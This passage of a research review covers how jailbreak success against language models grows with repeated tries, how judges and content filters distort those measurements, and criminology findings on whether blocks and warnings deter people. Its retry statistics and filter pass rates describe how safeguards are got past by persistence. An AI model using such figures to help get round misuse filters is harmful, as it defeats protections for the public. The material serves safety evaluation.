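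The measured average depends on when the tester gives up. In the worked example, a tester who stops after 100 tries on each request makes 40 tries per request on average. Stopping after 1,000 raises the average to 172, and stopping after 10,000 raises it to about 700. The median is 18 tries for any limit above 18. Feng and colleagues' fitted α was below 1 in 10 of their 12 setups, so the average seems to depend on the limit in most cases.

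A tester should therefore report the median, or the share of requests that pass within a fixed number of tries. Feng and colleagues also propose reporting how many tries it takes to reach a chosen success rate. Using 200 tries per request, they predicted that three setups would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 tries. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The paper's formula implies that a small α makes success rise slowly as tries increase, although its text suggests the opposite. If 30% of requests are still blocked after 100 tries, reducing that to 5% takes about 940 tries when α is 0.8 and about 8,800 when α is 0.4.

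### Errors in counting successes

All these figures depend on a judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge matters. They sent each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They counted a request as successful if the judge found at least one of the answers harmful.

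| Check | Requests counted as successful |
|---|---|
| No standard refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

The crudest check counted incoherent text as a success because it contained no refusal. Repetition still had a real effect, since this model had no successes on any of the three automated checks when it gave one answer per request, and the human reviewer found about 21 successful requests among the repeated ones. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the stricter judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

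Judging errors accumulate over repeated tries, just as lucky passes do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 39.5% of requests will appear to succeed within 50 tries even if none does. At 100 tries the figure is 63%. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers can therefore be far too unreliable for a test with 1,000 tries. A person can remove these errors by checking only the answers that the judge counted as successes.

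Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system. The test requests can be flawed too. Of ten requests classed as political misuse in one benchmark, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

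Published rates are also often based on different numbers of tries. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one technique succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, and the other succeeded on 31% with one try. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which technique was better. A published one-try rate usually understates how often a person who can retry will succeed, but a rate over many tries may overstate it if nobody has checked the successes.

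### From a bare model to a model with filters

The Feng and Nguyen studies tested whether models refused, with no separate misuse filter. An attempt against a filtered system must also get past the filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference the filter makes, using 417 harmful requests and several published attack techniques. They counted an attempt as passing a filter only if the filter flagged neither the request nor the answer.

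One technique succeeded on 98% of requests against Mistral 7B, an open model with no filter. Of those attempts, 37% passed OpenAI's moderation filter, 13% passed Llama Guard, and 5% passed o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model used as a filter. The success rate against a model and filter together can't be higher than these figures, because some attempts that pass the filter may not have produced a harmful answer.

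A low pass rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. Another filter, PromptGuard, let almost nothing through, but it also flagged all the harmless requests that Xin and colleagues had written on similar topics. Llama Guard flagged 6% of these harmless requests, and o3 flagged 14%.

Multiplying the model's success rate by the filter's pass rate does not reliably give the combined rate either. If 20% of attempts succeed against the bare model and 5% pass the filter, the product is 1%, but the true combined rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. At 5%, a person needs only about a fifth as many tries as at 1%. Xin and colleagues found signs that the two rates are related, since successful attempts on harder-to-attack models tended to be harder for filters to detect.

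Xin and colleagues also lacked the budget for large numbers of tries, and most of the techniques they tested had not been designed to evade filters. Their pass rates are therefore closer to those of a first attempt than to what a persistent person could achieve. A provider also can't use an α fitted in another test, because the value depends on the attack method, the model, the judge and the set of requests. To estimate its own α, it has to send repeated attempts through its whole system.

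Kazdan and colleagues suggest concentrating those attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often, since these determine the success rate over many tries. They also warn against extrapolating from the first few results, because the early trend may not last. If the provider can run as many tries as it expects from an attacker, it may not need a model. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026) found on reasoning tests that Beta models greatly improved predictions for more tries than had been observed, but that direct counting was more accurate for any number up to that.

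## What deterrence research found about certainty, severity and swiftness

The prospect of a sanction may deter people who could otherwise retry freely. Economists and criminologists have studied this kind of deterrence for decades, mostly for crimes such as burglary, robbery and drunk driving, and their findings may or may not apply to misuse filters.

Researchers describe a threatened punishment by its certainty (how likely it is), its severity (how harsh it is) and its swiftness (how soon it follows the act). In the eighteenth century the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that people fear a moderate punishment they are sure to receive more than a cruel one they may escape. Many judges later agreed. The standard economic theory of crime does not settle whether they were right.

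### Becker's model of crime

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Suppose the offence brings a gain G, the chance of punishment is c, and the punishment costs the offender f in money or its equivalent. For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, the offence pays if

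G > c × f

| Chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected cost | Does an offence worth $150 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | Yes |
| 20% | $1,000 | $200 | No |
| 10% | $2,000 | $200 | No |
| 1% | $20,000 | $200 | No |

Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a 1 in 100 chance of a year in prison or a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten years. Both risks average less than four days in prison.

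If certainty and severity were interchangeable, governments would have a good reason to prefer severity. Catching more people takes more police and courts, so a government could save money by catching fewer people and giving them longer sentences, which would keep the expected punishment the same. Becker shows that with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few very harshly. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems too harsh, as Becker mentions, and greater severity would then reduce certainty.

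Few people are exactly risk-neutral. Someone who would rather pay $200 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $20,000 is risk-averse, and an increase in severity deters that person more than an equal percentage increase in certainty. The reverse is true of someone who would rather gamble. Becker inferred that if the judges were right that certainty deters more, offenders must on balance like risk. The model is compatible with either ranking, so only evidence about behavior can decide between them.

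Impatience could also make certainty matter more than severity, even for people with no taste for gambling. One person might value each year of freedom at 95% of the year before it, and another at only 50%. If the first year in prison counts as a loss of 1, they would weigh prison sentences as follows.

| Sentence | Cost to the patient person | Cost to the impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
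| 5 years | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 12.8 | 2.0 |

Doubling a ten-year sentence makes it seem 60% worse to the patient person and almost no worse to the impatient one, while doubling the chance of receiving it doubles the expected penalty for both.

Another reason is that an arrest hurts even without a conviction, because the person may lose a job or the respect of family and friends. Suppose an arrest costs someone $2,000 and a conviction adds $10,000. With a 10% chance of arrest, and a 50% chance of conviction after arrest, the expected cost of an offence is $700. Raising the chance of arrest by half brings it to $1,050, while raising either the conviction rate or the penalty by half brings it to $950.

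### Nagin's conclusion about being caught

The criminologist Daniel Nagin has reviewed the evidence several times since the 1970s. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter on reforming criminal justice, he partly agrees with Beccaria but narrows the claim. The certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities that the police catch the offender, prosecutors bring charges, a court convicts, and the court imposes a punishment. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the probability of being caught. Nagin therefore concludes that "the certainty of apprehension" deters more effectively than the severity of whatever follows.

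The distinction matters for laws that require prison after a conviction, such as mandatory minimum sentences. These laws can make punishment more certain, but they don't make arrest more likely, and Nagin thinks the research doesn't show whether they deter. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the research agency of the US Department of Justice, puts this slightly more strongly, reporting no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. This lack of evidence is a gap in the research, not a finding that convictions don't matter.

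Other reviewers also rank certainty above severity. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) tentatively concluded that some US governments could probably reduce crime without spending more, by shortening sentences and spending the savings on police.

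### What happens when police numbers change

Comparing cities with many police officers to cities with few is misleading, because cities hire more officers when crime is high. Researchers have instead looked for changes in policing that had nothing to do with crime. In an extreme case, German occupying forces arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is nearby, rose less.

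Klick and Tabarrok used terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., from March 2002 to July 2003 to study how police presence affects crime. The alert level rose from "elevated" to "high" and back four times, for reasons unrelated to local crime. According to anecdotal evidence, police presence around the National Mall increased by about half during the high alerts. Nagin reports that crime fell by a statistically significant amount on those days.

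A much larger study, *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), covers 242 US cities from 1981 to 2018. It estimated the effect of each additional officer in two ways. One used federal grants for hiring police, which changed the size of a force for reasons largely separate from that year's crime. The other compared two independent counts of each city's officers to correct for errors in the records. Both methods gave similar estimates, with each additional officer preventing 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, or one for every 10 to 17 officers.

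More police could reduce crime without deterring anyone, by locking up more offenders. Criminologists call this incapacitation. Chalfin and colleagues' arrest figures suggest that it was not the main reason crime fell, because larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, and incapacitation would probably have required more. But each extra officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drug possession and liquor violations, which disproportionately affected Black Americans. Some of those arrests may have removed people who would have gone on to commit serious crimes.

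Nagin distinguishes between officers who catch offenders after a crime and officers whose presence prevents one, whom he calls sentinels. There is little evidence that better investigations catch many more offenders. The same is true of faster responses to emergency calls, since most victims call after the offender has left. Nagin thinks most deterrence comes from sentinels.

The best tests of this are experiments in "hot spots", the few places where crime is concentrated. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of hot spots and left the others as they were. Total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. In a later review by Braga, seven of nine evaluations of hot-spot policing found significant reductions in crime, and none found that much crime had moved to nearby areas.

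Sentinels also make certainty difficult to measure. If a guard stands outside a bank and nobody robs it, the bank adds no crimes or arrests to the statistics. The usual measure, arrests per reported crime, therefore leaves out opportunities where the risk of being caught was high enough to deter everybody.

### What happens when sentences get longer

California's three-strikes law requires a sentence of 25 years to life for anyone who commits a felony after two convictions for serious or violent felonies. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second such felony but convicted of a lesser crime. The two groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison, but only the first faced the third-strike penalty. That group had about 20% fewer arrests after release.

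That is a real effect, but it took an increase in the expected sentence for the next offence from about 60 months to at least 260. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in the punishment, was about −0.07. Helland and Tabarrok also estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crimes were worth.

Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, studied the sudden increase in penalties when people turn 18. In Florida, juvenile courts handle most crimes committed before that birthday, and adult courts handle those committed from that day on. Lee and McCrary estimate that the expected sentence after an arrest becomes about 230% longer overnight. Habits, wages and opportunities for crime also change in the late teens, but hardly at all from one week to the next. If longer sentences deter, serious crime should therefore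 drop abruptly at 18.

They followed 64,073 people whom Florida police had arrested at least once before age 17. Each week, they calculated what share of those not yet rearrested were arrested for a serious crime, such as robbery, burglary or car theft. The odds of arrest fell by 1.8% at 18, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The data rule out a fall of 11% or more, so the elasticity is at most about 0.05 in size.

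The share of arrested people formally prosecuted as adults jumped from about 20% just before their 18th birthday to between 60% and 70% just after it. The comparison would not have worked if prosecutors had sent most 17-year-olds to adult court. A small deterrent effect could also have been hidden if police were more willing to arrest adults. Lee and McCrary reduced that risk by counting only serious crimes, for which an officer would be unlikely to let a suspect go because of age.

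Hjalmarsson used a national survey to check whether young people know that penalties change when the law begins treating them as adults. Young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points at that age, so they had noticed at least part of the difference. Their own reports of offending showed no convincing change.

Lee and McCrary attribute the result to impatience. Their estimates fit poorly with people who value next year at 95% of this one, and better with people who discount the future so heavily that long and short sentences look much the same. They use a model of such behavior to conclude that doubling sentences would reduce young people's offending by at most 13%.

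Some studies found larger effects from harsher punishment. In 2006, Italy released many prisoners early on the condition that anyone who committed a sufficiently serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for reoffending, depending on how much time each had left. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that people with more time left were less likely to be rearrested. Levitt had earlier found a fairly large effect in the United States by comparing how juvenile and adult crime changed in states that altered their punishments for one group more than for the other.

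| Study | Change in punishment | Elasticity of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McCrary | Adult courts from age 18, Florida | 0 to −0.05 |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Third strike, California | About −0.07 |
| Levitt | Juvenile and adult punishment, US states | Up to −0.40 |
| Drago and colleagues | Unserved time added, Italy | −0.74 after 7 months, about −0.45 after 12 |

Levitt's estimate may include some incapacitation, because it relies on yearly data. Lee and McCrary found that people arrested just after turning 18 committed fewer new crimes within 30 days than those arrested just before, presumably because more of them were in custody. In yearly data, that difference would look like deterrence. The Italian result is harder to dismiss. Each former prisoner faced a definite, personal penalty, which may be more vivid than a general law, although the effect seems to have faded during the first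 year.

Nagin reconciles most of these findings by suggesting that severity has diminishing returns. Going from no punishment to a short one deters people, but adding years to a long sentence does little. An experiment on unpaid court fines by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski supports the first claim. They found that the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay, and called the effect "the miracle of the cells". Nonpayment was easy to detect and very likely to lead to jail, so the experiment also illustrates the effect of certainty.

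The effects of policing and three strikes are more similar than the slogan about certainty suggests. If doubling patrols reduces crime calls by 6% to 13%, the elasticity is between −0.06 and −0.13, much the same as for three strikes. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because doubling patrols need not double the chance of being caught. Still, the case for certainty seems to rest partly on cost, since a city can double patrols at a few street corners for a small fraction of what it costs to keep thousands of people in prison for 25 years.

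Serving a prison sentence also seems to do little to discourage reoffending. Nagin, Cullen and Jonson reviewed studies of reoffending and concluded that prison, compared with punishments such as probation, either makes no difference or makes people slightly more likely to offend again. Most of the evidence for deterrence concerns the threat of prison rather than the experience of it.

### Whether certainty works without severity

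Some researchers think the case against severity is a statistical mistake. In *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, Mendes and McDonald start from Becker's calculation of expected punishment, which multiplies the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence. If the police catch 40% of offenders, the courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 years. If any of the three numbers is zero, so is the result, so official punishment would deter nobody if the police caught every offender but the courts imposed no sentence.

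Many studies treat certainty and severity as separate influences and add their effects. This assumes that an extra year in prison deters equally whether the chance of conviction is 1% or 50%. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 published analyses to see whether this assumption affected the results. Of the 24 that multiplied certainty by severity, 15 found that severity deterred crime. Nearly all of those that added them found that severity had no effect.

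Mendes and McDonald also reanalyzed robbery, burglary and larceny rates in about 30 US states in 1970. The expected punishment was 1.8 months in prison for a robbery, about six days for a burglary and about three days for a larceny. An earlier study of the same data had added the components of expected punishment and found that time served made no difference. When Mendes and McDonald used a single measure of expected punishment instead, states where it was higher had lower rates of all three crimes.

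Nagin accepts that being caught must lead to something unpleasant if it is to deter. But it does not follow that making an already unpleasant punishment worse will deter many more people. A parking fine of zero would deter nobody, and a fine of $50 might deter nearly everyone who could be deterred. Both facts are consistent with multiplying certainty by severity, but we can't infer from them how much deterrence a $500 fine would add. An arrest can also lead to lost jobs and a damaged reputation, so being caught usually carries some penalty even when the court is lenient.

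The 1970 data are also weak evidence for either side. States with a lot of crime may respond by changing their punishments, so a correlation does not show which caused which. Durlauf and Nagin describe a further problem with errors in the crime figures. Suppose two states each have 1,000 burglaries and send 50 burglars to prison, but the police in one of them record only 800 of the burglaries. That state appears to have less crime and a higher chance of punishment, 6.25% instead of 5%. Certainty would therefore appear to deter burglary even if it had no effect.

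This error exaggerates the effect of certainty in particular, so the dissenters' complaint about the older studies is fair. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects*, a follow-up using the same data, extends this criticism. In its statistical model of robbery, a 1% rise in the arrest rate goes with a 1.87% fall in crime, and a 1% rise in time served with a fall of only 0.68%. The paper then splits each rate into its parts and argues that the true effect of arrests is about half that estimate for robbery and almost zero for burglary.

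However, the correction measures the effect of more arrests while the number of convictions stays the same, which is different from what the original estimate measured. A police force that catches more offenders will normally produce more convictions too. The paper's final test also uses the number of offences to help explain the offence rate, which leaves little for arrests or anything else to explain. Later work on sudden changes in policing is better evidence that certainty matters, because it does not depend on these ratios.

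Some police forces have tried to raise certainty and severity together for a narrow group. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, officers called gang members to meetings and warned them that after any serious violence the whole gang would face every available penalty, including prosecution for unrelated drug crimes. Many other US cities copied the idea. Early reports described dramatic falls in crime, but later evaluations of similar programmes found smaller ones. Because such programmes change many things at once, it is hard to tell which part works.

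### Swift punishment and the HOPE trials

Swiftness has received much less attention than certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure, according to Nagin, but also because theory gives no clear prediction. A person is better off paying a fine later, but may prefer to get a prison term over with. But someone who cares little about next year should also care little about a punishment that arrives then. If the impatience that Lee and McCrary infer is common among offenders, swift punishments ought to work well on them.

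In a 2024 overview of deterrence, NSI, a US research company, still ranks swiftness second, after certainty and ahead of severity. NSI adds that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. The best-known experiments on swiftness give mixed support for ranking it second.

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, began in Honolulu in 2004. Under ordinary probation, people could often fail several drug tests or miss several appointments before anything happened, and then face years in prison. HOPE replaced this with a small penalty for every violation. After a judge explained the rules at a warning hearing, participants called a hotline every weekday to learn whether they had to take a drug test. Those who failed went to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days.

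*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported a trial that randomly assigned 493 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, the differences between the two groups were very large.

| Outcome after one year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% |
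| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

The US government then funded a larger trial at four sites, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, described in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016). It again used random assignment, with more than 1,500 participants. Overall, the programme did not significantly reduce arrests compared with ordinary probation. Drug-related arrests fell at one site, and the effects on probation revocations and new convictions varied by site.

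The evaluators rated delivery as very good to excellent, so poor delivery is not an obvious explanation. The original success may have depended on something particular to Honolulu, such as the judge who created the programme or the laxness of ordinary probation there. Punishing every violation adds less where probation officers already respond to most of them.

Neither trial isolates the effect of swiftness. HOPE made punishment faster, more certain and milder at the same time, and added frequent testing and a personal warning from a judge. A trial of swiftness alone would have to give two groups the same chance of the same penalty and delay it for one of them. The four-site result still shows that a swift, certain and mild response to violations does not reliably reduce crime.

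### Learning from offences that go unpunished

Becker's model uses the real chance of punishment, but people act on the chance they perceive. NIJ notes that offenders often know little about the penalties for particular crimes. But they can learn about the risk of being caught from their own experience. Each time they offend without being caught, they have reason to think the risk is lower than they had supposed.

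Bayesian updating is a standard statistical rule for how a belief should change with new evidence. Suppose someone believes the chance of arrest is 30%, about as firmly as if they had watched ten offences lead to three arrests. After ten more offences without an arrest, the count is three in 20, so the estimate falls to 15%. After 20 more offences without an arrest, instead of ten, it falls to 10%.

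| Offences without an arrest | Estimated chance of arrest | Estimate if the next offence leads to an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 15% | 19% |
| 20 | 10% | 13% |

An arrest raises an offender's estimate of the risk of arrest, but by less as they gain experience. The person who is arrested after 20 unpunished offences still thinks the risk is less than half of what they believed at the start. Early punishment can therefore keep the estimate from falling, while the same punishment does less to restore it after a long run of unpunished offences.

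Anwar and Loughran (2011) tested this theory in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*. They used repeated interviews with about 1,300 young people who had committed serious crimes in Philadelphia and the Phoenix area. At each interview, the young people said which offences they had committed, whether the police had arrested them, and how likely they thought they were to be caught if they offended again. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested for it rated the risk 6.3% higher than if they had got away with it.

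More experienced offenders changed their risk estimates less after an arrest, as the theory predicts. An arrest for a violent crime raised the perceived risk of being arrested for violent crime and, perhaps slightly less, for crimes committed for money.

The change in belief is modest, and it doesn't necessarily change behavior. Hjalmarsson's young men also raised their estimates of the risk of jail without clearly offending less. But learning helps explain why visible police might deter more than police who are merely efficient. Visible police raise the apparent risk before the offense, when the person's only other evidence is a record of having got away with it.

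### Unpredictable enforcement

Punishment can be unpredictable in two ways. A train passenger who knows that inspectors check one passenger in ten knows the risk but can't predict whether they will be checked on a given journey. If the passenger doesn't know how often inspectors check, the risk itself is also uncertain, which economists call ambiguity. Becker's model allows for the first kind of unpredictability, but in it ambiguity should make no difference, because an even chance that the risk is 0% or 20% amounts to a risk of 10%.

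*On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk* (Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, 2011) found that vagueness about the chance of being caught strengthened deterrence when people thought that chance was low, but weakened it when they thought it was high. This makes some sense, since people who think the risk is low may worry that it is much higher, while those who think it is high may hope that it is lower. The pattern appeared mainly for offences that did not involve confronting a victim.

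*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could earn money by breaking a rule, at the risk of a fine. Making either the size of the fine or the chance of detection uncertain, while keeping the average the same, deterred more of them. Risk aversion could explain the effect of an uncertain fine, because people who dislike gambling would prefer a fixed $1,000 fine to an even chance of $500 or $1,500. The effect of uncertain detection is harder to explain that way, so it is better evidence that people dislike ambiguity itself.

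The stakes in such experiments are small, and participants have little time to learn. Someone who offends repeatedly learns roughly how often punishment follows, so the ambiguity fades. If the true risk is low, the learning that Anwar and Loughran describe will then weaken deterrence. A secret enforcement rate may therefore deter newcomers more than regular offenders.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a field trial of unpredictable enforcement against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The researchers worked with the police to randomly assign stations to different ways of running night-time checkpoints. Some stations always put the checkpoint at the location they considered best, while others rotated it among three locations. The researchers also varied how many nights a week the checkpoints operated.

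Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either, even though they were where the police thought they would be most useful. Drivers evidently learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads. With rotating checkpoints, taking another road didn't guarantee that a driver would avoid one.

This result seems to differ from the findings on hot spots, where extra patrols in fixed places reduced crime without moving much of it elsewhere. Drivers may find it easier to change their route than burglars or drug dealers do to change their territory. The advantage of rotation in Rajasthan also need not come from a dislike of ambiguity, because drivers who knew all three locations, and knew that the police chose among them at random, still could not have chosen a route that was sure to avoid the police.

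## Whether a block deters

Drunk drivers in Rajasthan avoided checkpoints because the police could punish them there. They would have had much less to fear from a checkpoint that only turned them back and let them try again a minute later. A misuse filter with no sanctions behind it resembles that second checkpoint, which suggests an argument that it deters nobody who can resubmit:

1. Deterrence works through expected consequences. People hold back because they think an attempt will cost them something.
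2. A block with no sanction costs only another try.
3. One pass is enough to get what the person wants.
4. The filter therefore delays a determined person but gives them no reason to stop.

The argument is strongest for people who badly want a single answer and can easily retry. For other people, at least one of its premises is often false.

### Expecting to fail

The first premise leaves out people who stop because they expect to fail. A burglar may walk away from a strong lock without thinking about the police. In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) mention research on cyber defence that aims for the same effect by making computers harder to attack.

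A filter can discourage people if they believe it will keep blocking them. That belief is correct if the filter is deterministic and they resend the same request. With a stochastic filter, people may give up before a request gets through. At a pass rate of 5%, 77% of people who stop after five tries will have been blocked every time. They were discouraged only because they didn't know that repetition works, and they could learn that from anyone who kept going.

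### What people do after a refusal

Some users leave after a block instead of trying again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this using the randomness of language models, which sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in the two situations, in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In seven of 13 samples, each covering one model, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, the estimate was that a refusal made users more likely to send another message, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying.

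A person who leaves a conversation may try again in a new one. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, sorted 275,635 requests for stories into groups of successive versions of the same request. When they could identify an earlier version, it came from a different conversation 94% of the time. Kireyev's method would count many of these people as having left.

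The story writers may not have been responding to refusals, but people can start again in the same way after a model refuses them. Kireyev's data also cover only the main model's refusals, and a separate filter might affect people differently.

### Warnings to people who have already broken in

A provider could add a warning to each block, hoping to stop people who ignore a plain refusal. The best-known test of such warnings involved computer intruders. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) used honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. Once an intruder got in, some of the computers displayed a banner warning that unauthorized users faced criminal and civil penalties, and that the institution monitored the system and might give evidence to the police. The other computers displayed no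 banner.

The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders continue but offend less, or more carefully, to lower their risk of punishment.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice service that rates crime-prevention programmes, breaks down 971 intrusions from the first experiment. The 42 computers with a warning banner had 520, or about 12 each, while the 44 without one had 451, or about 10 each. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the warned intruders stayed away.

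CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective" based on this study and two others. In one of them, by Wilson and colleagues, intruders broke into 660 computers, about half of which displayed a short notice that the system was under surveillance. The notice had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit or whether anyone came back. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports a difference within one subgroup in a trial of surveillance banners. Among intruders who had typed no commands on the first visit, 38% of those who had seen a banner typed some on the second, compared with nearly 50% of those who had not.

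In the third study, by Testa and colleagues, the banner did not affect whether intruders explored the computer or changed file permissions. That study seems to have used the same 502 computers as Maimon and colleagues' second experiment, so it may not be independent evidence. Threats may even increase intruders' activity. Howell and colleagues describe a study by Jones in which intruders typed more commands after a legal or a vague threat, and fewer after a moral appeal.

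How the experiments selected their subjects may explain much of this. The computers rejected every login until an intruder had made a set number of attempts, between 150 and 200 in Testa's study. Everyone who saw the banner had therefore already persisted through a long run of refusals, probably with the help of software. Despite the banner's threat, the researchers also let intruders keep using a computer for 30 days, so anyone who returned had evidence that ignoring the banner had no consequences.

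### Warnings to people looking for illegal images

Warnings have worked much better on less committed people. In three randomized trials, researchers advertised fake pornography sites to young men. They sent some of those who clicked straight to the site's entrance, showed the others a warning first, and counted how many in each group tried to enter.

Two of the trials used a site that supposedly offered "barely legal" pornography, as a lawful substitute for illegal images of children. *Effects of automated messages on internet users* tested warnings about harm, police tracing and illegality on 419 people. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* tested a threat and messages offering help on 474 people. The third trial, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, involved 528 men. Its fake site promised free pornography to men who uploaded a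 sexual image of a woman.

| Warning | Tried to enter without it | Tried to enter after it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 73% | 48% |
| A threat, or an offer of help | About 75% | 35% to 47% |
| Sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 60% | 43% |

CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", though fear of punishment may not be the main reason they work. Messages that offered confidential help worked about as well as threats, so part of the effect probably comes from interrupting people and making them think. Men who saw no warning also had one fewer page to click through, so the trials can't separate the effect of the words from that of the extra step. A block also interrupts people, which suggests that even a filter with no sanctions would turn some people away.

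The trials measured one visit per person, and in at least two of them the researchers deleted repeat visits from the same IP address. The trials therefore show who hesitated but not who returned later.

Data from a real website come closer to answering that question. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) studied warnings on Pornhub in the United Kingdom. Users who searched for terms associated with child abuse images saw a warning and a chatbot that offered to direct them to a confidential support service. Over a year, about 2.18 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning, almost 82% of them only one. In 5,637 sessions, or roughly one in 400, the warnings seemed to have no effect. Between these extremes, sessions with up to seven warnings tended to include a smaller share of such searches towards the end.

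The 82% figure probably overstates how many people stopped. The site tracked sessions with cookies, so one person who returned several times in a private browsing window could appear as several sessions with one warning each. Some search terms were ambiguous, and many people might have searched only once even without a warning. Scanlan and colleagues could not check this because they had no data from before the warnings began. They also don't know whether people continued their search on other sites.

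In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied a change Google made to its warning in February 2025. The old warning mainly told people how to report illegal images, and the new one emphasized consequences and offered help. The researchers followed about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new warning. Their comparison group was 372,000 sessions in five countries that had no warning before or after the change. The new warning reduced the share of sessions with a further search for such images by 3.8 percentage points. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on an offer of help. The 3.8-point reduction is the new warning's benefit over the old one, so the total effect of having a warning may be larger. Like the Pornhub figures, it doesn't cover people who came back in a later session.

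The closest parallel to a filter without sanctions is Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymity network Tor. Ahmia blocks searches for illegal images but cannot punish the people who make them, because it does not track its users. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested eight warnings and a neutral message there. In 140 days, Ahmia blocked 3.1 million of 19.6 million searches. Clicks on links to help rose from 8.7% of blocked searches to 15.7% after the new messages appeared, although a simpler page layout probably accounts for some of the increase. The share of searches that Ahmia blocked did not detectably change, even on days when the message mentioned arrest.

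Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that threats of tracing are less credible on Tor. The search engine Ahmia had blocked searches for illegal images and offered help for years, and those searches fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled, so their result doesn't prove that blocking had no effect. But Ahmia still received, and blocked, about 22,000 such searches a day. The records contain no identifiers, so it's unclear how many came from people who had used Ahmia before.

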